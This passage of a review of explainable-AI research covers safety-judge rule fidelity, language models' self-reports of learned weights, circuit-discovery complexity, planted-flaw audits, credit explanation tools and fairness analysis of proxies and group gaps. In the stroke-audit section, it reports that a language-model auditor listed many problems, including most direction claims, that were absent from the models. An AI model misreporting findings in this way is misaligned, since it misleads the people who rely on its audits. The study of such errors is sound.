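Gajcin and colleagues also measured fidelity, because checking that a label follows from the reasons does not show that the judge follows the rule. They tested rules for two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, on seven datasets. Fidelity was 95 to 98 percent on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, but these datasets contain only harmful requests, so a rule that labels everything harmful would do about as well. On the four datasets that clearly mix harmful and harmless texts, fidelity ranged from 57 to 84 percent.

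Without the FactReasoner check, the fidelity of the rules for Granite Guardian fell from 88 to 5 percent on one dataset and from 99 to 0 percent on another, but rose on a third.

Gajcin and colleagues also see it as an advantage of the rules that rewording a text affects them less than it affects the judges. When they pasted unrelated text around the items in one dataset, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. This would be an advantage if the rules were to replace the judge, but as an explanation of the judge, they omit the important fact that irrelevant padding changes its decisions.

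In a small study, 18 employees of the researchers' organisation saw either these rules or rules based on single words, and predicted the judge's decisions on ten prompts. They were right 60 percent of the time with the new rules and 58 percent with the word-based ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both results are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing on a yes/no question, which suggests that rules in plain English can be hard to apply.

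### Asking a language model for its criteria

A language model can also describe its own criteria, but its answer may be only a plausible guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by training models to use criteria that no one could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights.

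The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights that the models had actually learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used separate conversations to ask the models how heavily each attribute counted, so that the models could not look back at their choices.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
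|---|---|---|
| Models without the trained-in preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models with the trained-in preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences that nobody trained in, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, so the improvement does not come from memorising the answers. The last two rows use new decision-makers and the preferences that the models already attributed to them. Common sense could explain some of the accuracy there, because a model may both choose and report as most people would.

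These correlations are well above chance, but the reports can still be seriously wrong. If weights and reports followed a joint normal distribution centered on zero, nearly a third of the reports would have the wrong sign at a correlation of 0.54, and nearly a quarter at 0.75. A bank that relied on such reports could tell an applicant that a short credit history helped her when it had counted against her. People are not much better at this, since the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in human studies is about 0.80.

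The experiments build on two earlier studies. In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that a language model trained to predict its own answers predicted them better than other models could. But it might have worked out each answer first, which would show nothing about its reasons. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky or cautious choices and found that they could then describe this tendency. Plunkett and colleagues extended that approach from broad tendencies to numerical weights.

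They do not conclude that the models introspect, because training on choices may also have created a separate habit of describing those choices correctly. Later training could then change a model's decisions without changing its descriptions. They also tested only choices that involve weighing a few attributes. In the hate-speech study, Wang and colleagues found that explanations written by language models were less reliable than word scores for detecting bias. Self-reports are therefore an easy source of hypotheses, which auditors need to check against the model's decisions.

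### Finding the responsible parts of a network

An investigator with full access to a network can look for the neurons that produce a decision. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons. It is sufficient for an input if, with all the other neurons switched off, it gives the same output as the whole network.

Suppose a network implements the loan model with two neurons. Neuron A fires for applicants with high income and low debt, neuron B fires for those with high income and a favoured postcode, and the network approves if either fires. For an applicant with all three advantages, either neuron alone is a sufficient circuit. An investigator who studied only such applicants could report A as the whole mechanism and conclude that postcode does not matter. A circuit sufficient for every applicant must include both neurons.

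*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies such questions for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network that large language models also contain.

| Question | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | complete for the second level |
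| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which sufficient circuit contains a neuron that it cannot lose? | polynomial time | open |

A sufficient circuit is harder to find for all inputs than for one, unlike a sufficient set of input features in a neural network, which was easier to find for all inputs. Checking a circuit for one input takes a single run, so the only hard part is searching for a small circuit. Checking it for every input requires a second search, for an input on which the circuit fails. Finding a set of input features doesn't require both searches, because the minimal set that suffices for all inputs is unique.

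Adolfi and colleagues report that the first four questions remain intractable even for shallow networks. That result assumes that certain problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, but the NP-hardness results do not depend on this assumption. Finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is also intractable.

The question in the last row is easy because the investigator can switch off neurons one after another, in any order, until the output changes. The circuit that remained just before that step is sufficient, but it would not be without the last neuron removed. Repeated halving finds such a step faster, in about 20 runs for a million neurons. But the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if the effect is small, is suited to this easier problem. This may explain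 why its circuits are often larger than necessary and fail on new inputs. Later work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), aims to develop automated methods with provable guarantees.

Narrower questions can also be tractable. If an investigator suspects ten particular neurons, switching off every combination of them takes only 1,024 runs per input. The investigator can also easily find every neuron that is active for all of one set of inputs and none of another, such as letters that do and do not mention a landline. Such a neuron may respond to the mention of a landline without affecting the decision, but the search stays tractable even if the investigator also requires that changing the neuron changes the output.

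## Tests on models whose criteria are known

A bank's real model, unlike the loan model, has no short formula to check an explanation against, so people tend to judge the explanation by whether it sounds reasonable. A loan officer would probably accept "income and debt" as the criteria and object to "income, debt and postcode", although only the longer list is correct.

Researchers sometimes make the same substitution. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) proposes a measure of how accurately an explanation picks out the inputs that matter. The paper supports the measure by showing that explanations with higher scores tend to match a list of emotional words for film reviews, or regions that people marked in photographs. But a network might have learned to rely on the "3/10" that some reviewers type at the end. An accurate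 explanation would then point to the "3/10" and match the word list poorly.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known criterion in a model, hiding it from the investigator and checking whether the investigator's method recovers it. Kim and colleagues did this with image networks they trained on captioned photographs.

### An audit of 32 stroke models

The most thorough recent test of this kind is *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, by Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang, from November 2026. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. For each patient they had 25 facts recorded at entry, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network to predict two outcomes: death within six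 months, and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and added one flaw to the output of every copy:

- An underestimated subgroup: the model predicts too low a risk for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women with one particular type of stroke.
- A reversed risk factor: drowsiness, for example, lowers the predicted risk when it should raise it.
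- An implausible step: the risk jumps up or down above an arbitrary cut-off, such as a blood pressure of 179.

The subgroup and step flaws shifted the log-odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50 percent into 27 or 73 percent.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run code and query each model on any patients it invented, but it could not see inside the models and did not know which copies had flaws. It audited each of the 32 models in three separate sessions, which took a median of 16 minutes. In each session it had to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, all in a form that a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first session.

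The surrogates had a mean R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard surrogate that the researchers fitted themselves. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42, so they are more useful for running tests than for reading. Seeing the weights hardly helped, raising the mean R-squared for the two clean neural networks from 0.947 to 0.951.

The separate list of problems is the better test, because a surrogate can score this well and still omit a serious flaw. If a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, a flaw that lowers them by 1 for 6 percent of patients accounts for about 2.5 percent of the variance in the log-odds. A surrogate that left it out could still have an R-squared of about 0.975.

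GPT-6 Astra reported the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 sessions on flawed models. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of 24 models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 80 to 99 percent. It missed the smallest reversal, of a factor that had shifted the log-odds by only 0.29 in the clean model. It found a reversal that affected just 1 percent of patients but changed their log-odds by 3.85 on average.

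A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, also using only queries. They wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, while the language model had to rely on its own knowledge of those factors. But the language model's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment did not test how well it would find a kind it had not been told to look for. The ability to find such flaws is the main reason to prefer a general auditor to a script. The 24 flaws were also large, and all the models came from one public dataset that the language model may have known.

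### False alarms and real but trivial findings

The sessions produced 1,132 reports of problems. Liu and Yang checked them on the models by program. A step passed, for example, if the partial dependence curve jumped by at least 0.25 at the reported cut-off. They had expected at most 10 percent of the checkable reports to fail, but 60 percent did. Afterwards they sorted the failures by what the model actually did:

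| Reported problem | Passed | Present but too small | True only for some patients | Not found | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 | 0 |
| Wrong direction | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 | 43 |
| Subgroup | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| All | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 | 43 |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real. The small steps had a median size of 0.15, enough to raise a risk of 50 percent to about 54 percent, and nearly all tree-based models have many such steps. The check could not find in the model what 164 of the reports described, and these were 15 percent of all checkable reports.

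That rate varied widely between kinds of report. Only 9 percent of reported steps were absent from the model, compared with a third of reported subgroups and 55 percent of the checkable claims that a factor worked in the wrong direction. At least 21 of the 22 direction claims that passed were the planted reversals, so at most one of the other 92 passed. Direction claims were the least reliable, yet a hospital would probably act faster on a claim that a danger sign lowers the model's predicted risk than on a report of a small step.

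The order of the list helps only if the model has a serious flaw. In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, the planted flaw came first. On the clean models, 21 of 24 sessions still listed at least one problem. The top problem passed the check in 6 of these sessions and was missing from the model in 11. Someone who does not know whether a model is flawed therefore has to test even the first item, which takes only a few more queries and no patient records.

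The auditor, a language model, also listed 601 relationships in the clean models that established knowledge would not predict. Of these, 68 (11 percent) held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A conventional statistical search of the training data produced a list of 101, of which 28 percent held. When both lists were limited to relationships that passed a check on the training data, the rates were about equal, at 33 and 30 percent. The auditor's list had 19 distinct relationships that passed this check and held in the later patients, and the conventional search had found 16 of them. An accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned, so it is a poor source of medical discoveries unless the relationships it describes are tested on new patients.

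### Importance scores with a known answer

Liu and Yang put the flaws into the model's output, so they knew the model contained them. Many other tests put the criterion into the data and train a model on that data. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, did this in 48 simulated settings, with 50 datasets each. Some features affected the outcome, some were pure noise, and some were proxies, which did not affect the outcome but could be correlated with a feature that did. In some settings the outcome was a simple sum, and in others it depended only on products of two features.

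They trained six types of model and scored the features in three ways: by how well a model predicts from the feature alone, by how much worse it predicts when retrained without the feature, and by SAGE with conditional removal. For each score, they took as many top-ranked features as there were true drivers and counted how many of them were true drivers.

Retraining two large pretrained models and three kinds of boosted trees without each feature in turn identified 94 to 99 percent of the drivers when the outcome was a simple sum or had thresholds, but 79 to 83 percent when it consisted only of products. Scoring features one at a time cannot find such drivers even in principle, as in the example of the two coins. SAGE also did well on curved relationships, identifying about 98 percent of the drivers with the pretrained models, but the researchers ran it only with 10 features because 50 would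 have taken too much computation. All these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would do on real data, where an analyst does not know how many drivers to pick.

A linear model, the elastic net, did much worse. Retraining it without each feature in turn identified only 37 percent of the drivers when the outcome consisted of products. This reflects the limits of the model more than those of the score. A linear model cannot represent a product, so it never learned the criterion, and an accurate explanation of it should not report that criterion. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen therefore divide the total error into a part due to the model and a part due to estimating the score, though they measure only the total. A test of the explanation method alone should use a model with the criterion built in.

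Even then, the right answer depends on the definition of importance. Suppose the outcome is the product of Z and W, and Q is a proxy for Z. Retraining the model without Q should give Q a score of zero, because Q adds nothing once Z is known. The Shapley value should give Q a positive score, because Q improves the prediction when W is known and Z is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that neither result is an error. A test that counted every positive score for a proxy as a mistake would penalise SAGE for following its definition.

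Success on a small planted model may also be weak evidence that a method works on a large one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be inferred from SHAP values about a model's other decisions. If the model may be a decision tree of any depth, nothing can be inferred, because for a random sample of other cases, every pattern of decisions that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. This holds for any finite number of explained cases, so averaging their SHAP values into a global score does not help. If the tree is known to be shallow, the explanations do rule out some patterns. The loan model is a tree of depth three, so SHAP values can provide some information about its other decisions.

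### Commercial tools on the same credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest comparison of explanation tools for lending before these experiments, run by the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford professors. Seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, applied their tools to the same models of credit default, and the researchers added several open-source tools. The models were built from real credit-bureau records, with no planted answer to check the explanations against. The simpler models used 44 features and the complex ones more than 600.

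For each model, the companies named the ten features that mattered most overall and the direction of each effect. The researchers then changed all ten in the favourable direction for every applicant and measured how much the predicted risk of default fell. They compared this fall with those from changing ten random features and from changing the ten features most closely correlated with the named ones.

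Tools based on SHAP beat both comparisons in 14 of 16 cases. The two failures were among the six SHAP tools tested on XGBoost, so a company's implementation of SHAP can determine whether it works. Permutation importance did well on the logistic regression, but only one of three versions did well on each of the complex models. Two tools that averaged other kinds of local explanation did worse than random features on the logistic regression.

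Beating random features is a low standard, however, and even a perfect result would not show that a list is complete. Suppose a tool is allowed to name two features of the loan model, and it names income and debt. Making both favourable for everyone raises the approval rate from 37.5 to 100 percent. No list can do better, yet this one omits postcode, even though naming income and postcode would do equally well. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that without a known answer they could only compare tools with each other and with these benchmarks.

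### How far methods disagree

The same project compared the ten features that different tools named for the same model. Pairs of tools shared an average of 6.8 features on the simpler models and 2.0 on the complex ones. Chance explains part of this gap, because two random lists of ten would share about 2.3 features if drawn from the simpler models' 44, but fewer than 0.2 if drawn from the complex models' 600.

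Much of the disagreement on the complex models came from near-duplicate features. One tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late. When Blattner and colleagues grouped features into families, average agreement rose from 2.0 to between 5.0 and 7.4, depending on the grouping. Part of that rise is automatic, because two lists are more likely to overlap when there are fewer categories. Agreement on the family may be enough for a bank that wants to know whether late mortgage payments matter, but an engineer who has to decide which column to remove needs agreement on the individual feature.

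Some differences between tools' scores would remain even if every tool computed its score perfectly. *GRANITE* traces the differences between scores of the same general type to how the method hides features and how much of each interaction it credits to a single feature. Both choices affected the loan model's scores. Debt's two Sobol indices differ because only one counts interactions, and the unused group label gets credit only under conditional removal. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things, so their average would have no clear meaning.

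When explanations of different models disagree, the models may really use different criteria. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that make the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, the three most important features were not the same, and in 8.0 percent the two lists had no feature in common. Repeating the SHAP calculation on the same model and input gave identical values, so these differences did not come from sampling.

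### How far measures of accuracy disagree

When two methods give different explanations, measures of accuracy can disagree about which is more accurate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three common measures for local explanations. Sufficiency measures whether the model still gives the same output when it receives only the features that the explanation names. Comprehensiveness measures whether the output changes when those features are removed. Infidelity compares the changes in output that the explanation predicts with those that occur when the input changes. They prove that for any two of these measures, there are cases in which the two rate different explanations of the same output as better.

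A variation on the loan model shows how this happens. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either high income and low debt or a guarantor and savings. An applicant has all four, and "removing" a feature means setting it to "no". One explanation names her high income and low debt. It is perfectly sufficient because these alone would get her approved, but it fails on comprehensiveness because without them she would still be approved for her guarantor and savings. Another explanation names her high income and her guarantor. It fails on sufficiency because these two alone would not get her approved, but it passes on comprehensiveness because she would be rejected without them. The two measures therefore rank the explanations in opposite order.

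Both measures are valid. The first explanation is right if the bank means "these facts were enough", and the second if it means "without these facts we would have refused you". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports an accuracy score has to justify the measure by what the explanation is meant to claim and the setting in which people will use it. The same problem arises with measures for global explanations. For example, the additive surrogate matched the loan model poorly by R-squared but reproduced all of its decisions.

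### Whether people can predict the model

An accurate explanation can still fail to teach people how the model decides. Researchers usually test whether people have learned this by asking them to predict the model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict the output for a new input, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see an input with its output and predict how changing the input would affect the output.

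*ConSim* (2025) describes a study design suited to global explanations. Participants first receive the explanation and a description of the task, then study some examples with the model's outputs, and finally predict the outputs for new examples without further help. Comparing their accuracy with that of a group who saw only the examples would show what the explanation added. Because such studies are expensive, *ConSim* also allows a language model to replace the participants. According to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, however, these language models can bypass the explanation. A language model that can already tell whether a film review is positive will predict a good classifier's output regardless of the explanation.

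In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a task in which people could not rely on prior knowledge. They showed 200 participants irregular curves and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. There was actually no AI, and class A curves had an added peak somewhere while class B curves had an added dip. The curves had many other peaks and dips of similar size, so participants needed a heat map that highlighted the added one. For three of the four groups, the researchers moved part of the highlighting away from it. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

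| Overlap of the heat map with the right region | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the two least accurate heat maps were almost useless, even though more than half of the highlighted area was in the right place. The difference between 85 and 100 percent overlap was too uncertain to interpret, so it is unclear whether small improvements in an explanation's accuracy help its readers.

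Among the people shown perfect heat maps, some predicted very well while others did little better than chance, and only 14 of 51 could state the rule. Some who predicted well described a wrong pattern. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their performance only when the heat maps were perfect, so someone may be satisfied with a poor explanation without having learned anything from it.

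The participants saw heat maps for individual curves and had no experience with such data, so the percentages do not apply to a bank's analysts reading a global report. But the analysts, too, could probably predict a model's decisions without understanding how it makes them. Someone who believes that the loan model approves every high earner will predict 87.5 percent of its decisions correctly without knowing that debt and postcode matter. A study that reported only this person's accuracy would count the explanation as a success.

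*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations improved people's understanding in some studies but added to their workload without improving performance in others. They tended to help when people wanted to know the effect of each variable in a table of data, such as records for predicting reoffending. They did not help when people could check a decision by reading the text it was based on. People also did little better than guessing with the written rules for language-model judges.

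The format of an explanation may also make it hard to understand. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study with experts on explanations under the EU's data protection law, a global SHAP plot for a credit model did not improve the participants' understanding. They found it misleading and too hard for an average consumer, and one said that a user would need training to interpret it. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common these complaints are.

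It is even less clear whether explanations help people notice a model's faults. Baer and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong, and others in which explanations reduced this overreliance. The survey mentions a study in which global explanations kept users from trusting a model too much. But a person can distrust a decision without knowing what is wrong with the model. The stroke audit suggests testing this directly by giving people a global explanation of a model with a planted flaw and counting how many find it.

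## What a global explanation can show about fairness

People can agree on a model's criteria and still disagree about whether it is fair, because they may be asking different questions. One person may ask whether the model uses a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity whose use in decisions is restricted by law. Another may ask whether it uses a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. A third may ask whether there is a group gap, a difference between two groups in the share of decisions that are favourable.

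Suppose the bank's applicants are split equally between groups A and B. In group A, 80 percent have a favoured postcode, compared with 20 percent in group B. Income and debt do not depend on the group, and half of each group are high earners. The model approves high earners unless they have both high debt and an unfavoured postcode, and it refuses everyone else. It therefore refuses 10 percent of the high earners in group A and 40 percent in group B, so it approves 45 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B overall.

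| Question | Evidence that answers it | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model read the group? | Proof that the group is redundant, or a change to the group entry alone | No |
| Does it use a proxy? | A test of how well the features predict the group, then a change to those features | Yes, postcode |
| Is there a group gap? | Approval rates for each group | Yes, 15 points |

A gap between groups in a model's decisions means that the model uses group membership or features that carry information about it, at least in combination. Otherwise the features it uses would have the same distribution in both groups, and so would its decisions. But a model can use a proxy, or even the protected attribute itself, without producing a gap.

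### Protected attributes that the model does not read

If a protected feature is redundant for every possible applicant, it provably never changes a decision. Bassan and colleagues connect this kind of redundancy with earlier formal work on bias, which treats protected features as ones a model should not need. A proof of redundancy is stronger evidence than a low importance score, since a score can be zero even when the feature affects decisions. But the model may still use proxies for the feature, and its outcomes may still differ between groups.

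Removing the protected attribute from the inputs gives the same assurance and has the same limit. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and explains that it fails because names on a CV or a person's browsing history can reveal the attribute.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) show in *Explainability for fair machine learning* that stopping a model from using sex directly can do little to reduce the gap between men and women. They trained a model on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it so that its output no longer depended directly on sex. The two models agreed on more than 98 percent of test cases, and the gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. The second model relied more on marital status and on the person's relationship to the householder, such as "husband" or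 "wife".

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposed treating a mean absolute SHAP value near zero for the protected attribute as a sign of equal outcomes. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, prove that this works for a linear model with independent features, and give a counterexample with dependent ones. In the counterexample, a feature takes the values 1, −1, 2 and −2 equally often, and its square determines the person's group. If the score equals the feature, group membership has a SHAP value of zero for everyone, under both marginal and conditional removal. But if a bank approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of the people whose feature is 2 or −2, and nobody in the other group.

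Whether a model uses a protected attribute can also depend on how it would treat kinds of people who do not appear in the data. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses a German credit dataset that contains no single women borrowing to buy a car. A model that approves car loans for single people and one that approves them only for single men would treat every applicant in the dataset identically, although only the second uses sex. The paper therefore also counts an explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination if everyone in the dataset to whom it applies shares the same protected characteristic. This test identifies a proxy but does not prove a disadvantage, since the model might approve women just as often for other reasons.

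### Proxies

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well a feature, or a set of features, can reveal the protected attribute. Proxy use is how far the feature influences the model's output. In the loan example, postcode has capacity because guessing an applicant's group from it is right 80 percent of the time. It also has use, because changing only the postcode changes the decision for a quarter of each group.

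An average measure of association can be low even when a few of a feature's values almost fully reveal a protected attribute such as sex. In the census data, the mutual information between the relationship feature and sex is only 0.271, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands are male, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as wives are female.

A feature can also reveal which group someone belongs to for some people but not others. Weerts and colleagues discuss a British case about a swimming pool that gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Whether someone qualified revealed their sex if they were between 60 and 64, but revealed nothing about it if they were 50 or 70.

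Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing value. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, measures the strength of its evidence as

B = [p / (1 − p)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here p is the group's share among people with that value, and π is its share of the whole population. Comparing B with a fixed threshold requires equally strong evidence for small and large groups. By contrast, a rule that flags a value when 95 percent of the people with it belong to one group requires a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but 614 for one that makes up 3 percent. In one simulation, more than 90 percent of the people in one range of a feature's values belonged to a group that made up a fifth of the population. The test detected this even though the feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02.

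The choice of threshold remains open. In the loan example, four in five people with an unfavoured postcode belong to group B, so the postcode's B is 4. Sharma uses a threshold of 19 in the simulations and 3 in an example with real census data. The test would flag the postcode at a threshold of 3 but not at 19, even though the postcode alone is responsible for the whole gap between the groups.

Testing features one at a time also misses combinations that together predict a protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Attendance alone may be a poor predictor of sex, but attendance and age together can predict it perfectly. They suggest training a model to predict the protected attribute from several features at once, preferably a model of the same type as the one under study, so that it can find the same patterns.

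To test whether a model uses a suspected proxy, an investigator changes the proxy's value in the input and observes the output. This edits the entry without changing the fact it records. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming. Editing the subject on the form would hardly change the score, but studying a different subject might have given the applicant more programming experience and so a different score.

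A feature with both capacity and use can still be unlikely to involve discrimination. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) gives the example of a model that uses a genetic test to predict sickle cell anaemia. The test result is associated with race, but much more closely with the disease. Tschantz warns that auditors can find some capacity in almost any feature and need a way to set priorities. One option is to concentrate on proxies whose use produces a gap between groups.

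### Group gaps and surrogate fidelity

Measuring a group gap requires no explanation of the model, only its decisions and each person's group. Lenders often do not know an applicant's ethnicity, so they estimate it from surname and address, which adds error. Someone who has a published surrogate but no access to the model might try to calculate the gap from the surrogate instead. The three short rules that each matched 87.5 percent of the loan model's decisions show why this is unsafe:

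| Rule | Approvals in group A | Approvals in group B | Gap | Fidelity in group A | Fidelity in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 45% | 30% | 15 points | | |
| High income | 50% | 50% | 0 | 95% | 80% |
| High income and low debt | 25% | 25% | 0 | 80% | 95% |
| High income and favoured postcode | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 95% | 80% |

Two of the rules hide the gap and the other doubles it, and their overall fidelity gives no hint of this.

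The possible error is easy to bound. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the model on a share e of N decisions, and a group makes up a share q of the applicants. At worst, all eN disagreements fall within that group and go in the same direction. The group has qN members, so

|surrogate's approval rate − model's approval rate| ≤ eN / qN = e/q

For the three rules, e is 12.5 percent and q is one half, so the error in either group's approval rate can be at most 25 points. The largest actual error is 20 points. The bound is much weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 5 percent of applicants and the surrogate has 98 percent fidelity, the surrogate's approval rate for that group could be off by as much as 40 points.

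Analysts should therefore report fidelity separately for each group. A group's approval rate can be wrong by at most 100 percent minus the fidelity for that group, and the gap between two groups' rates can be wrong by at most the sum of their limits. If fidelity is 98 percent in both groups, the gap is accurate to within 4 percentage points, however small the minority is.

### Attributing the gap to features

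Importance scores do not show which features produce a gap between groups. In the loan model, income accounts for 69 percent of the variance in decisions but contributes nothing to the gap, because it has the same distribution in both groups. Postcode accounts for 16 percent of the variance but the entire gap.

Begley and colleagues obtain this result with Shapley values by changing what the method divides among the features. They define the worth of a set of features S as the gap that remains when the model knows only those features:

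v(S) = E[f_S(x_S) | group A] − E[f_S(x_S) | group B]

Here f_S is the model's expected output given the features in S. In the loan example, v(S) is 15 points for every set that contains postcode and zero for every other set. Postcode therefore gets 15 points whatever order the features are revealed in, and income and debt get none.

The features' contributions always sum to the gap. When Begley and colleagues removed the census model's dependence on sex, the contribution of sex fell to zero, but those of marital status and relationship rose, and the gap hardly changed. An analyst who checks the gap as a whole will therefore not mistake a shift between features for an improvement.

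A feature's contribution to the gap can be positive or negative. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds a test of whether each contribution is statistically significant. On census income data, age and working hours disadvantaged women in most versions of the method, while marital status disadvantaged men.

They also point out that a feature's contribution to the gap does not show who would gain from a change. If a feature helps both groups but helps one more, reducing its role can make both worse off. In the loan model, if the bank stopped accepting a favoured postcode in place of low debt, both groups' approval rates would fall to 25 percent. This would close the gap, but group B's rate would drop by 5 points. If the bank instead approved every high earner, both rates would rise to 50 percent, which would also close the gap, but the bank would take on more applicants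 with high debt.

Correlations between features make the attribution harder to interpret. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) shows that a gap can come from differences in how features vary together, as well as from differences in their averages. Suppose everyone has an unfavoured postcode and, in each group, half the people have high incomes and half have low debt. In group A the same people have both advantages, while in group B nobody has both. The model approves only the people with both, which is half of group A and nobody in group B. The Shapley method assigns 25 points of this 50-point gap to income and 25 to debt, although neither feature differs between the groups on its own, so an analyst would be wrong to conclude that group B has lower incomes.

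### The cause of the gap and its justification

These contributions do not explain why the groups live in different postcodes, or why the bank's model favours some postcodes over others. People in the favoured postcodes may repay more often because jobs there are more secure. Or lenders may have refused for decades to serve group B's neighbourhoods, which would have damaged credit histories there. The model would have the same formula in both cases, and every global explanation would be identical.

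Some definitions of proxy discrimination depend on why the proxy predicts the outcome. Weerts and colleagues describe one by Prince and Schwarcz, under which proxy discrimination occurs only when the proxy is predictive because the protected characteristic itself affects the outcome. For example, an insurer might use membership of a support group for Huntington's disease to predict health costs. Membership predicts costs because it reveals a genetic mutation that causes the disease, so this would count as proxy discrimination. A hiring model might instead use the vocabulary of an application letter, which reflects education. If education also makes people less likely to be religious, the model will disadvantage religious applicants, but this definition treats that as a more general kind of indirect discrimination. Distinguishing the two cases requires causal evidence about the world.

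Masking postcode in the existing loan model would close the gap, but a model retrained without postcode might use another proxy, as the census model did.

A proxy may also be useful for a legitimate purpose. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Barocas and Selbst's argument that criteria relevant to a decision often also reveal membership of a protected group, so withholding them can make decisions less accurate. The loss is sometimes small. In Sharma's census example, the lowest levels of education were a proxy for one racial category. Removing education reduced the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma also adjusted the education feature so that it revealed less about race, and one type of adjustment preserved between 51 and 89 percent of the feature's benefit.

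*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes preferring the model whose proxies have the weakest total power. This is most attractive when several models are equally accurate, because the bank then loses no accuracy by choosing that one. The proposal leaves open how much proxy power is acceptable in the chosen model.

### Procedural and outcome fairness

Outcome fairness concerns who receives favourable decisions. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues list three common standards: equal approval rates, equal error rates, and equally reliable predictions. A model generally cannot satisfy all three at once.

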